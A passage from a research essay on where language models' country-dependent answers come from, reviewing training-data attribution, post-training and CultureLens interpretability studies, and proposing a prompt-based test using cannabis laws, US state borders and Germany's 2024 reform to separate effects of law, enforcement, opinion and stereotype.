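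The task can also change the answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that answers differed markedly depending on whether the model was asked to adapt them to a user from a country, play a person from that country, or forecast what its people would say. Researchers who change the wording to check a result should therefore keep the task the same.

### What each explanation predicts

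Each row below assumes that only one explanation applies. In practice several may combine, for instance if a model has learned the law on cannabis but its answers about theft reflect a stereotype. The last column assumes that the new wording keeps the same task and facts and adds no legal cue.

| Explanation | The act changes | The country's name changes | The wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written law | The gap appears only for acts that the two laws treat differently | Countries with the same rule get similar rates, whatever their reputation | The gap stays |
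| Enforcement | The gap follows the risk and severity of punishment for each act | Countries with the same statute can get different rates | The gap stays |
| Social tolerance | The gap follows opinion on each act | Countries with similar opinions get similar rates, even if their laws differ | The gap stays |
| Stereotype | The gap keeps its direction across many acts, whatever the law on each | Countries with similar reputations get similar rates | The gap survives a new option order, but may shrink if a first name replaces the nationality |
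| Artefact | The gap follows features of the prompt, such as where the unlawful option stands | Rates follow refusals, translation or other side effects of the name | The gap shrinks, disappears or reverses |

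## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

These predictions all concern a model's answers, which can't show on their own where a pattern came from. The claim that a model absorbed something from its training data is causal. It means that the model would have answered differently if trained on different text.

Testing this directly requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. Much of the research therefore uses OLMo, a family of models with public training data. When only a model's weights are public, researchers can still intervene in its calculations to see which information it uses.

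### Searching the training data for food and clothing

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) introduced MEMOED in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. It is a method for judging whether a model's link between a culture and an item was memorised from its pretraining documents. They had OLMo-7B finish sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture would eat or wear, sampling 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. A second model picked out the foods and garments from the completions.

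The researchers then searched OLMo's pretraining data for documents that mention both the item and the culture. A document supports the link if it mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and if the item is close enough for the model to have read both at once. A document with up to twice as many mentions of other cultures can also count, but only if the item is within two sentences of the culture's name. For each item and culture, MEMOED then calculates

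contribution score = documents that support the link ÷ all documents that mention the item

Finally, MEMOED compares the item's scores across all the cultures for which the model produced it. If a culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the item counts as memorised for that culture. Biryani passes this test for India, but roast turkey doesn't pass it for any culture. If the model produced the item for five cultures or fewer, MEMOED instead picks the one with the highest score, provided that score exceeds 1/110.

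An item produced for six or seven cultures can never meet the threshold to count as memorised, because among six or seven numbers, none can be more than about 2.45 standard deviations above the average. A larger problem for studying law is that the item has to stand out for a few cultures. If half the world's countries ban an act, the ban won't stand out for any of them, even if the model learned each country's law from documents.

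By this measure, OLMo had memorised 46% of the 2,370 foods and 26% of the 1,002 garments it named, but these memorised items rarely appeared in its responses. Generic items that it gave for more than half of the cultures, such as chicken or jeans, made up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. The number of memorised foods rose with the number of documents that mention a culture (correlation 0.67). Items from well-documented cultures also appeared in responses about other cultures, such as a kimono worn by a Korean neighbour.

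A model might likewise learn the distinctive legal rules of countries that people write about a lot, and fall back on generic or borrowed rules for the rest. Lawyers found a higher error rate for Sydney than for Los Angeles, which would fit this pattern. However, MEMOED only shows that the model's output and its training data contain the same association. Li and colleagues did not remove documents to see whether the output changed.

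### Matching phrases and changing the text

OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data, has the same limitation. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral dilemmas in six languages. About 3% of the text in the English answers matched the training data word for word, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap. Of the documents matched to English answers, 96% came from pretraining and the rest from later stages. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from many sources and does not copy moral judgments.

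Low overlap is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show where the judgments came from. A document could have shaped the model's judgment about theft without sharing any phrase with its answer, and a stock phrase could match thousands of documents that had no influence. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't establish that a document caused a judgment. Some of their other findings follow almost automatically from matching phrases. For example, they report that 89% of the web sources matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese, but a Chinese phrase will seldom match text in any other language.

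Removing text and retraining the model is a much stronger test. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with two smaller OLMo models. They chose facts that a model had learned during a short stretch of pretraining, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both terms in the fact, and repeated the training from the version of the model saved just before the stretch began.

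Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. The replaced documents therefore contributed to learning, but those a simple search would find were only part of the cause. If this is true of capital cities, it is probably also true of a country's attitude to cannabis, which people rarely state in one sentence.

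Nadkarni and colleagues also edited documents without replacing them. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in texts that mentioned a stereotyped profession, and the models' gender bias decreased. This is a better precedent for research on norms because the edit changed one association and left the rest of the text unchanged.

Researchers can also add text to a model's training data to test its effect. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that media scripted or curated by the Chinese state appear in training datasets, and gave an open-weight model extra pretraining on such material. From six studies, they conclude that government control of the media already influences what models write. In one of the six, described in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, they asked GPT-5.5 about politics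 in 38 countries, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's media were, the more the local-language answers favoured those in power. This comparison is only a correlation, so they added the pretraining experiment.

State media could have a large influence on what models learn in some languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they make up up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. If official outlets also supply much of the writing about crime in a language, a model may learn how the authorities portray the law, which can differ from how they apply it.

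### Post-training and the developer's country

A model's apparent view of a country could also come from the model's developer. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, compared two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. Each model agreed or disagreed with statements from an online debate site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The researchers converted the answers into scores on six cultural dimensions, including acceptance of hierarchy and indulgence. They report that the models reflect the values of their developers' countries.

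The evidence for this is weak. The main comparison used only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which exaggerates their differences. The scores based on all the statements show no clear divide. On each of the six dimensions, the two models from at least one country were further apart than the two countries' averages. On indulgence, for example, the two Chinese models differed by 0.81 points on a scale from −2 to 2, while the Chinese and American averages differed by only 0.14. Wang and Suresh likewise found that the language of a prompt affected the default jurisdiction more than the developer's country did.

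Negru and colleagues suggest that any national values enter mainly during post-training, but they didn't test this. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models through post-training and found that the first stage, in which a model learns from example responses, largely sets the values it expresses. Later training on common datasets of paired preferred and rejected responses changed these values little, because the two responses in a pair usually expressed similar values.

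Later stages of training can still change which questions a model will answer. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Over three stages of post-training, a large OLMo model's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give hardly changed. When models refused, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers were slightly closer to the survey results than the answers they gave when they didn't refuse (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The models may therefore have learned the local opinion even when they refused to state it. But the gap is small, and the refused questions may have been easier to get right.

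The kind of text used in further training matters too, as Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tried to show. They trained a separate add-on for each of ten cultures, using World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles, short scenarios about social norms, or a mixture. Every add-on then had to identify offensive posts from all ten cultures. If training had captured a culture, its own add-on should do best on its posts, which the researchers measured with

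distinctiveness = average over cultures of (own add-on's score ÷ best add-on's score)

For Llama 3.1 8B, this score rose from 0.76 with survey data alone to 0.89 with the scenarios added. For Gemma and Qwen it rose by only 0.02, and adding Wikipedia articles too lowered it to between 0.73 and 0.86. The measure is also flawed because ten identical add-ons would get a perfect score of 1. Qwen's high scores, mostly around 0.9, could therefore mean that the training made little difference. The experiment doesn't settle whether surveys are a poor way to teach a model how people behave, though they may well be.

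### What CultureLens measured

The most detailed evidence about how models use a country's name comes from CultureLens, the benchmark that *The Culture Within* introduced in October 2026. Its 9,261 scenarios are based on customs in 75 countries, as documented in the Cultural Atlas, a website of country profiles. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is not to open gifts immediately.

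For each custom, a DeepSeek model wrote a scenario that doesn't name the country. It also wrote separate sentences, one naming the country, one stating the true norm and one stating a false norm that contradicts it. For 3,495 scenarios, there is also a sentence about a relevant value, such as avoiding offence. The researchers combined these sentences into eight conditions and tested three open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The models chose between two options in one version of the test and gave free advice in another. Two other models judged whether the advice fitted the documented custom, and agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The table shows how often the free advice fitted the custom.

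| The prompt adds | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Value | 64% | 61% | 75% |
| True norm | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Country and value | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country, value and true norm | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Country and false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Naming the country improved free-form advice by 15 to 23 percentage points, but improved choices between two options by only 6 to 11 points. The models already picked the right option 70% to 78% of the time without knowing the country, which left less room for improvement. A test with lettered options, such as the simulated-crime study, may therefore miss part of the effect of naming a country.

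When the prompt named no country, the models behaved much as if it had named the United States. Their advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

The researchers found a similar pattern inside the models. Just before a model starts to answer, it has converted the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Writing h for this state, they measured how far a country's name moved it:

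shift = ‖h(with country) − h(without country)‖ ÷ ‖h(without country)‖

Of the 75 countries, the United States produced the smallest shift in all three models, at 52% to 73% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking five. Countries with larger shifts also gained more from being named (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). A small shift could have other causes, such as how often a country's name appears in text, but the advice points to the same default. However, all the prompts were in English, and Wang and Suresh's results suggest that the default would differ in Chinese.

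### Knowledge overridden by a false norm

When the prompt included a false norm, the models' advice fit the real custom less often than when the prompt left out the country. The models may never have learned the custom, or they may have learned it but followed the prompt instead. To find out which, the researchers stopped the models from using the false norm after processing it.

A language model passes a prompt through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on earlier words when it processes later ones. The researchers blocked this mechanism so that the answer could not draw on the words of the false norm. Separately, they erased the norm by replacing the numbers that represented it with the average for the rest of the scenario. Erasure was the only method they could use on Qwen, because most of its layers work differently.

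Blocking the norm in every layer raised the share of fitting answers from 18% to 58% in Llama and from 14% to 67% in Gemma. The higher figures almost equal the results from naming the country without stating a norm. The next table groups customs by whether a model got them right ("known") or wrong ("not known") when given only the country's name.

| Answers that fit the real custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
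|---|---|---|---|
| Known, false norm stated | 26% | 18% | 53% |
| Known, norm blocked | 89% | 86% | – |
| Known, norm erased | 85% | 86% | 93% |
| Not known, false norm stated | 7% | 7% | 27% |
| Not known, norm blocked | 14% | 26% | – |
| Not known, norm erased | 27% | 31% | 23% |

Removing the false norm usually restored the right answer for customs the models had learned, but mostly failed to produce it for customs they had not. Removal could not have supplied missing knowledge, so the false norm had overridden the models' knowledge without destroying it.

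Blocking the norm in every layer is close to deleting it from the prompt, so much of this recovery was to be expected. Blocking it in only a few layers is more informative. Blocking four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%, while blocking a later group of layers did not help. The models therefore take in the norm at a particular depth, and erasure showed that they take in true norms at the same depth. They seem to do little to check a stated norm against what they have learned about the country.

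How the prompt presented the norm mattered more. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5% to 8% of answers fitted the real custom. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the figure rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept a false norm, apparently because they could then link the claim to a particular place.

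Following the prompt isn't always a mistake, since a user who says that people open gifts immediately may be describing their own family or a hypothetical case. In a small sample of Qwen's answers that followed a false norm, most attributed it to the prompt, whereas Llama usually presented it as the country's real custom. Llama's answers are clearly errors, but many of Qwen's could be reasonable readings of the request. Even if Qwen had learned that prostitution was illegal in country C, following the prompt could also explain why its prostitution rate there rose so steeply in the simulated-crime study once the prompt ruled out legal consequences.

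Fine-tuning showed that knowing a custom and resisting a false claim about it are separate abilities. When the researchers trained the models on correct answers for named countries, free advice improved by 5 to 12 points, but the models became even more likely to accept false norms. After the researchers added examples that corrected a false norm, the share of answers that fitted the custom despite a false norm rose to 85–92%. The effect was as strong for eight countries left out of the training, so the models had learned how to treat claims rather than more facts about particular countries. However, their advice fitted the custom 5 to 7 points less often when the stated norm was true, and they became less willing to follow genuine requests from people in the scenarios.

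### From customs to law

CultureLens covers gifts, greetings and family duties, but not offences and penalties. It shows that a country's name can trigger specific knowledge in a model and that this knowledge can shape the model's advice. Applying this finding to law is an inference. Models may learn customs from travel guides that describe what people do, while much writing about law describes what a court decided or what a statute says. CultureLens also tests advice rather than predictions of what someone will do. The customs come from one website that the models may have seen in training, and the three models are fairly small.

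A matching study of law would replace the customs with acts that some countries permit and others punish, such as accepting three grams of cannabis. The prompt would either name only the country or add a true or false statement of its law. The study would record the simulated person's choice and test in a separate conversation whether the model could state the law. If blocking a false statement restored the original difference between countries, the statement had not erased the model's earlier associations. But those associations might concern, for example, Dutch habits rather than Dutch law.

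To separate the two, a researcher could find how a true statement of the law changes the hidden state, then remove that component while the model answers a prompt that names only the country. If the simulated Dutchman and Frenchman became more alike, the country prior would depend on information about law. An intervention that disrupted everything about the Netherlands would have a similar effect, so the researcher would also need to remove the component for customs in the same way, for comparison.

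The training data could provide a more direct test. A search like MEMOED's could count how many documents about cannabis in each country mention penalties and how many only describe people using it, and then check which count better predicts the country prior. As with food and clothing, this would only be a correlation. For causal evidence, a researcher could edit the documents as Nadkarni and colleagues edited pronouns, changing what they report about French law but not what they report about French behaviour. After retraining, the quantity of interest would be

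effect of legal text = P(takes cannabis | France, edited text) − P(takes cannabis | France, original text)

The same edits should have little effect on theft in France or cannabis in the Netherlands. Without these comparisons, the researcher could not distinguish a change in the model's knowledge of French cannabis law from a general change in how it portrays French people. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have learned the law from documents the search missed, as the OLMo models evidently did with some facts.

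## A test that separates the explanations

Retraining a model on edited documents would give the best evidence about where a country prior comes from, but few researchers have the training data or the budget. A set of prompts is much cheaper and works on any model. It can show whether the model's choices follow the law more closely than they follow enforcement, opinion or a country's reputation, though not which documents the model learned from. The design below is a proposal, not a published study, and the rates in its worked examples are invented.

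### Choosing the acts

The test needs acts for which law and social tolerance differ in some countries. Affairs are one example, because Turks and Indonesians condemn them equally but only Indonesia punishes them. Cannabis is another, because Nebraska permits only medical use but 47% of adults there want recreational use to be legal too (Gayman, 2026, *Nebraskans' support of legal cannabis is growing*).

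The test must then pair each act whose legality differs between countries (X) with an act that is illegal in every country tested (Y). If simulated people from one country do X more often only because the model portrays them as rule-breakers, they should do Y more often too.

Y should resemble X in most respects other than legal status. For cannabis, Y could be cocaine, which Germany, Austria and every US state prohibit. Theft would be a worse choice because a stereotype like GPT-4's conservative-to-liberal scale would push cannabis and theft in opposite directions. That difference could look like an effect of cannabis law.

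A comparison act for affairs is harder to find, because sexual acts that are crimes everywhere usually harm someone. One solution is to add an act that is legal everywhere but that the same people disapprove of, such as a secret dinner with a former lover. The comparison works as long as the law on the comparison act is the same in both countries, and using a legal act also helps separate the effect of law from that of opinion.

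The test needs more than one or two pairs. In the second study by Powdthavee, the divergence between languages ranged from 0.040 to 0.341 across the 15 ambiguous stories, so a test with a single story could have found a small divergence or a large one, depending on the story. A dozen acts in a dozen countries would be a reasonable start, with each country's law on each act coded in detail and by date.

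### Building the prompts

Every profile should appear once for each country, with only the country changed. Otherwise, small differences in the mix of profiles can easily outweigh the effect of the country. When Wang and colleagues simulated country A with Qwen, 0.4% of people with jobs stole the handbag, compared with 18% of unemployed people and 41% of people with gang involvement.

Income can't be held constant in every sense, because a salary that is modest in Germany is very high in India. The profile could describe "an average income for the country", which keeps the person's relative position the same. Choosing scenes in which money doesn't matter also helps.

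The test should vary the country's name separately from any background text about its society. The software that Wang and colleagues used already has a setting for each, so a researcher can run the name alone, the background alone, both, and neither. The result with the name alone measures the country prior. If countries differ only when the background text is present, the model is responding to the researcher's description of the country.

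An invented country, say Veldoria, provides a further check because a model can't have learned its law. If the prompt describes Veldoria with the background text written for India, and simulated Veldorians then behave like simulated Indians, the text is enough to explain the result. Several invented names would be better than one, since a name can sound Slavic or Spanish and carry associations.

Veldoria can also show whether the model uses legal information at all. In a separate condition, some prompts state that Veldoria permits cannabis and others state that it prohibits it. If the simulated choices don't differ between the two, the scene is unsuitable, and finding no difference between real countries would not show that the model is ignorant of their laws.

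The scene should take place in the person's home, in their own country. This avoids both the "foreign city" problem in the simulated-crime study and local rules about public places. In Germany, for example, adults may not use cannabis in the presence of anyone under 18, according to Polizei NRW's police leaflet *Konsumcannabisgesetz (KCanG)* (2024).

The earlier example of a friend who offers cannabis needs changing too. German law now lets adults possess cannabis, but giving it to a friend is generally still an offence. A scene that involves only possession would be cleaner: "While clearing out a drawer at home, he finds three grams of cannabis he had forgotten about." He can keep it or throw it away. A third option, such as deciding later, would be hard to score because he would still possess the drug.

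The researcher should write at least ten paraphrases of each scene, none with a legal cue, and run each paraphrase with the options in both orders. The researcher should also allow the model to decline, and count refusals separately from lawful choices.

The researcher should ask about the law in a separate conversation. A single yes-or-no question is a poor measure because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In Prior and colleagues' test of recent German amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 sometimes reached the right outcome without help, but its reasoning was never fully correct. The researcher could instead ask whether keeping three grams at home is an offence, what the penalty is and when the rule took effect, wording each question in several ways. The model's stated belief about the law is then the average probability it assigns to "lawful".

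### The core measure

Let p(X|c1) be the probability that a simulated person from country c1 does X. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit p = log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The core measure, which can be called the excess gap, is

excess gap = [logit p(X|c1) − logit p(X|c2)] − [logit p(Y|c1) − logit p(Y|c2)]

The first bracket is the difference between the countries on the act whose legality differs. The second is the difference on the act that both countries prohibit. Suppose that X is lawful in c1 but not in c2, and the model gives these rates:

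| | c1 | c2 | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (lawful only in c1) | 6% | 2% | 1.14 |
| Y (illegal in both) | 3% | 1% | 1.12 |

People from c1 do both X and Y three times as often as people from the other country. The excess gap is therefore only about 0.02, so the higher rate of X doesn't appear to be an effect of the law. If Y had been 1% in both countries, the excess gap would have been about 1.14. The odds of X would still be about three times as high in c1, but a general tendency toward rule-breaking would not explain the difference.

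This result depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap is 4 for X and 2 for Y, which leaves 2 points that might be due to the law. Logits are the better choice if a stereotype multiplies the odds of every act by a similar factor, but nobody knows whether stereotypes work this way. The researcher should choose the scale in advance and look for partners whose rates are close to those of X, because the two scales then give similar results.

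The choice of partner, Y, can matter even more. The rates that Wang and colleagues published for Qwen give an excess gap of about 2.0 (approximate 95% interval 0.6 to 3.4) when X is prostitution, Y is theft, c1 is country D and c2 is country C. This seems to support an effect of law. With assault as Y instead, the excess gap is about −1.2 (−3.3 to 0.9), which seems to count against one. The profiles also differed between the two countries, so neither figure is a fair test, but the example shows why each X needs more than one partner.

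### Separating law from enforcement and opinion

The excess gap removes anything that affects X and Y equally. It doesn't remove an opinion about X alone. If people in c1 are relaxed about cannabis but not cocaine, a model that has learned this will produce an excess gap even if it has learned nothing about the law. With many acts and countries, a regression can estimate the separate contributions. For act a in country c,

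logit p(a, c) = α(a) + γ(c) + β₁ law(a, c) + β₂ enforcement(a, c) + β₃ tolerance(a, c) + β₄ belief(a, c) + error

α(a) is how readily simulated people do act a across countries, and γ(c) is how readily simulated people from country c do the acts overall. If the language model relies on a stereotype, γ(c) will vary widely between countries. Law is 1 if the act is lawful and 0 if it is not. Enforcement is the risk of a penalty, so its coefficient, β₂, should be negative. Tolerance is the average survey rating, and belief is the language model's answer about what the law is. Frequency of the act can be added where good surveys exist, as they do for cannabis.

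The excess gap is the simplest case of this equation. With two acts and two countries, α and γ cancel out, which leaves, apart from error,

excess gap = β₁ Δlaw + β₂ Δenforcement + β₃ Δtolerance + β₄ Δbelief

Δ is the difference between the countries for X minus the difference between them for Y. The excess gap measures the effect of written law only if the other three parts are zero or cancel out.

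A single γ(c) can't capture a stereotype like GPT-4's, which varies by act type, so the regression should give each country a separate term for each broad type of act. This requires the law to vary between countries within each type, which is another reason to use many acts.

The regression works badly if the explanations are closely correlated. If the correlation between law and tolerance is r, and the other terms are unrelated to both, the standard error of the law coefficient grows by a factor of

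1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

The factor is 1.15 at r = 0.5 and 2.3 at r = 0.9, where the test would need about five times as much data to be as precise as at r = 0. Choosing acts on which law and opinion disagree keeps r low.

The researcher should run the regression with and without the belief term, because knowledge of the law would normally affect choices through belief. Including the term could therefore bring the law coefficient close to zero even if the law matters a great deal. If the coefficient is positive without belief and close to zero with it, the simulated choices follow the law as the model states it. If adding belief hardly changes the coefficient, the model may have learned conduct that the law has shaped without learning the rule, or the legal questions may have measured its belief badly.

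Cases where the model is wrong about the law are especially informative. Suppose a model's answers wrongly describe keeping cannabis at home as lawful in Austria, and its simulated Austrians keep the cannabis more often than other evidence would predict. Their choices then match those answers rather than the actual law. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have inferred both the law and the behaviour from Austria's reputation.

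### Neighbouring states with different cannabis laws

Countries differ in many ways that a regression can't include, so it helps to compare places that share much of their culture but have different laws, such as American states. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (2026), which cites each state's statutes, lists 24 states and the District of Columbia as having legalised recreational cannabis for adults as of May 2026, and three states as prohibiting all marijuana products.

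*The Divided States of Cannabis* (City of Los Angeles, 2026) lists Missouri and Illinois among the states with recreational programmes, but not their neighbours Kansas and Indiana. One prompt could describe a man in Kansas City, Missouri, and another a man in Kansas City, Kansas. The two cities are in the same metropolitan area, so the men could work for the same employer and watch the same local news. If the model makes the man in Missouri more likely to keep the cannabis but no more likely to keep cocaine, knowledge of state law is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a similar difference between the Netherlands and France.

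USAFacts notes that marijuana remains illegal under the federal Controlled Substances Act even where a state permits it, so the legal questions have to ask about state law explicitly. The federal ban can't explain a difference between the two cities because it applies equally in both. Some states that haven't legalised recreational cannabis have decriminalised possession, so the researcher should record the actual penalty.

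The comparison doesn't fully control for opinion, because people often vote for the laws they live under. Missouri legalised recreational cannabis by a ballot vote in 2022, and more tolerant states are more likely to pass such a measure. Kansas and Indiana don't let citizens propose laws by ballot, so their laws may stay strict after opinion has changed. The best pairs are neighbouring states where surveys show similar opinion.

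A model may also have learned little about individual states, and would then treat the two men alike. The legal questions can detect this lack of knowledge. If the model answers them correctly for both states but still treats the men alike, it has learned the laws but does not use them in the simulation.

### Germany's 2024 reform

A reform changes the law while much else about the country stays the same. Germany's cannabis act, for example, took effect on 1 April 2024 (official evaluation, Iberl, Rebmann and Schreier 2026). Section 3 of the act covers permitted possession (Bundestag document). Adults may carry up to 25 grams in public and keep up to 50 grams and three living plants at home (Polizei NRW).

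Before the reform, possession was a criminal offence, although prosecutors could drop cases involving small amounts for personal use. Three grams at home is now well within the limit, which is useful because the rules near the limit are more complicated. In Bavaria, carrying between 25 and 30 grams brings a fine of €500 to €1,000, according to Freistaat Bayern's *Teil 2*, the state's schedule of fines.

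The scene should also leave out where the cannabis came from. Growers' associations, which supply their members, could apply for permits only from 1 July 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Fragen zur Weiterentwicklung der Cannabisgesetzgebung* (2026). A man who bought cannabis in May 2024 would probably have bought it illegally, though he could lawfully keep it.

A researcher could compare models whose training data end before the reform with models whose data end well after it. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so a second country is needed to show how much the simulated choices would have changed anyway. Austria is a natural choice because it shares a language with Germany and kept its ban. Researchers have already used it to study driving under the influence of cannabis after the German reform, according to UKE's *Publications*, a list from the Hamburg university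 hospital that works on the evaluation. Writing G and A for the logits of keeping the cannabis in Germany and Austria,

reform effect = (G after − A after) − (G before − A before)

Suppose the rate for Germany rises from 20% in the older models to 30% in the newer ones, while Austria's rises from 16% to 24%. The estimated effect of the reform would be only about 0.03 in log-odds, because most of Germany's rise would come from the newer models portraying people in general as more willing to keep cannabis. Repeating the calculation for cocaine and subtracting the result would remove any change in how the models portray Germans and drugs in general.

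The comparison requires reliable training cutoffs, and developers don't always publish them. Prior and colleagues left DeepSeek out of one of their tests for this reason. A model with a cutoff before April 2024 may still have been trained on text about legalisation, because the German government had promised it in 2021 and newspapers discussed the drafts for years. A model whose data end in May 2024 will have been trained on far more text about the old law than about the new one, so the newer models should have cutoffs at least a year after the reform.

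Changing the date of the scene can help separate the explanations within a single model. In one prompt a man finds cannabis in February 2024, and in another the same man finds it in June 2024, after Germany legalized possession of small amounts in April. German attitudes and the country's reputation can hardly have changed much in those four months, so if the model's answers shifted sharply for Germany but not for Austria, that would be good evidence that it uses the law. Finding no such shift would be less informative, because models are bad at matching a date to the version of the law in force.

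### What else changes with a reform

Attitudes can change before a reform and help to cause it, or change afterwards as people get used to the new law. In Nebraska, where voters approved medical cannabis in 2024, support for full legalisation was 44% that year and 47% in 2026, according to Gayman. A change that small may be sampling error, but larger changes are possible over a decade. A model trained on newer text could therefore absorb more tolerant attitudes without learning the statute.

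News coverage changes even faster. A reform produces thousands of articles that mention Germany and cannabis together, which could strengthen the association between them whatever the articles report about the law. A failed reform can help test this because it produces coverage without changing the law. *Recreational cannabis to stay legal; public records law to expand in Mass* (LeMoult and Turken, 2026) reports that Massachusetts voters kept recreational cannabis legal in November 2026. If later models make simulated people in Massachusetts much more willing to keep cannabis, coverage alone may be able to produce such a shift.

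The German reform changed the law without changing how often people use cannabis, at least at first. Bindler and Stoica (2026), in *Cannabis Use Largely Stable Following Partial Legalization*, found no systematic short-term change in use in surveys or wastewater. Recorded cannabis offences fell from about 174,000 in 2023 to about 62,000 in 2024, according to an interview with Bindler published by DIW (2026), a Berlin economic research institute. Bindler attributes most of the fall to cases that are no longer crimes.

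A model that had learned how often Germans use cannabis should therefore show little change. That would be a faithful simulation, but a researcher looking only for an effect of law would count it as a failure. Keeping cannabis that is already in a drawer is different from using it, so the survey results are only a rough guide to what real people would do in the scene.

Written law and enforcement changed together in Germany as a whole, but enforcement changed more in some states than in others. Before the reform, prosecutors in Berlin dropped cases involving small amounts more readily than prosecutors in Bavaria did. The act then made possession lawful in both states, so enforcement changed more in Bavaria. If a model follows enforcement, its simulated Bavarians should change more than its simulated Berliners. If it follows written law, the two groups should change by about the same amount.

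The "after" period has not ended. As of mid-2026, the German government had not changed the two main cannabis laws, according to MOZ's *Drogenpolitik* (2026), a regional newspaper report. American laws may also become more restrictive. Trela's *Cannabis Policy in 2026* describes various efforts to repeal or restrict legalisation, so the researcher should check every law again before testing a new model.

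### How many answers the test needs

Rare choices make all of these comparisons imprecise. In the simulated-crime study, Qwen chose theft for 3 of the 10,000 people in country C. From that count, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of thefts over many repeated simulations is about 0.6 to 8.8. The upper end is about 14 times the lower end, so the published count is of little use for comparing countries.

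The excess gap combines four such rates and inherits the uncertainty of each. If k is the number of people who chose the act out of n, then approximately

(standard error)² = sum over the four rates of [1/k + 1/(n − k)]

In the worked example, with 10,000 runs for each rate, the standard error is 0.14, so the excess gap of 0.02 has a 95% interval from about −0.26 to 0.30. This interval rules out a threefold effect of the law, but not a 25% increase in the odds.

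The next table shows how many runs per rate give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that multiplies the odds by 1.5, at the 5% significance level. These numbers apply if all four rates are about equal.

| Rate of the act | Runs for each act in each country |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 640,000 |
| 1% | about 19,000 |
| 10% | about 2,100 |
| 30% | about 900 |

More common acts therefore take far fewer simulations to study. Many simulated people might keep cannabis they found in a drawer, but very few would smash a bottle over someone's head.

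Reading the probability of each answer from the model is better still, because it removes the randomness of sampling. A single run is enough to show that a model assigns 0.03% to "keep". This works for open-weight models that answer with one letter. It is harder with commercial services that don't provide these probabilities, and with models that write out their reasoning first, since the probability then depends on what they happened to write.

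The researcher should average the probabilities across profiles before taking the logit. Suppose one profile has a 0.1% chance of keeping the cannabis and another has a 20% chance. The average is about 10%, but averaging their logits and converting back gives 1.6%. That would badly understate the rate in a simulation where a few profiles account for most of the rule-breaking.

More runs or exact probabilities can't make up for having too few countries or acts. A million runs would measure the difference between Germany and Austria very precisely but would still compare only one pair of countries. Estimating the effect of law in general requires many combinations of act and country in which the law varies independently of opinion. The uncertainty should also reflect variation between paraphrases, which repeated runs of one wording can't measure.

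### Reading the results

Before running the test, the researcher should decide how large an effect would matter. A reasonable threshold is an excess gap of 0.41, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the whole 95% interval lies above 0.41, the gap is large enough to need an explanation. If the whole interval lies between −0.41 and 0.41, as in the worked example, the researcher can conclude that any effect is small.

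| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Written law | β₁ is positive across many acts without the belief term. The model states the law correctly, and its choices change at state borders and after the German reform, for cannabis but not cocaine. |
| Enforcement | β₂ is negative with law held constant. Simulated Bavarians change more than Berliners after the reform. |
| Social tolerance | β₃ is positive with law held constant. Simulated Turks and Indonesians are equally reluctant to have an affair, and the gap between Turkey and France also appears for a secret dinner. |
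| Stereotype | γ(c) varies widely and the excess gaps are small. The same countries have high rates for cannabis and cocaine. |
| Artefact | The gap changes with the paraphrase or option order, disappears when refusals are counted separately, or appears for Veldoria without any background text. |

Several explanations may each be partly right, and the regression can support more than one. A model's answers might depend on the law for cannabis but on a stereotype for theft, so the researcher should report results for each type of act as well as the overall coefficients.

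Some results would leave the question undecided. If law and tolerance are too closely correlated to separate their coefficients, a good fit doesn't show which one the model has learned. The results would also be inconclusive if β₁ were positive only because of one act or one country, or if the excess gap changed sign with a different partner, as it did with Qwen's published rates. A reform effect would be hard to interpret if the newer models still described the old law when asked directly, because they might have absorbed the change in opinion or news coverage instead.

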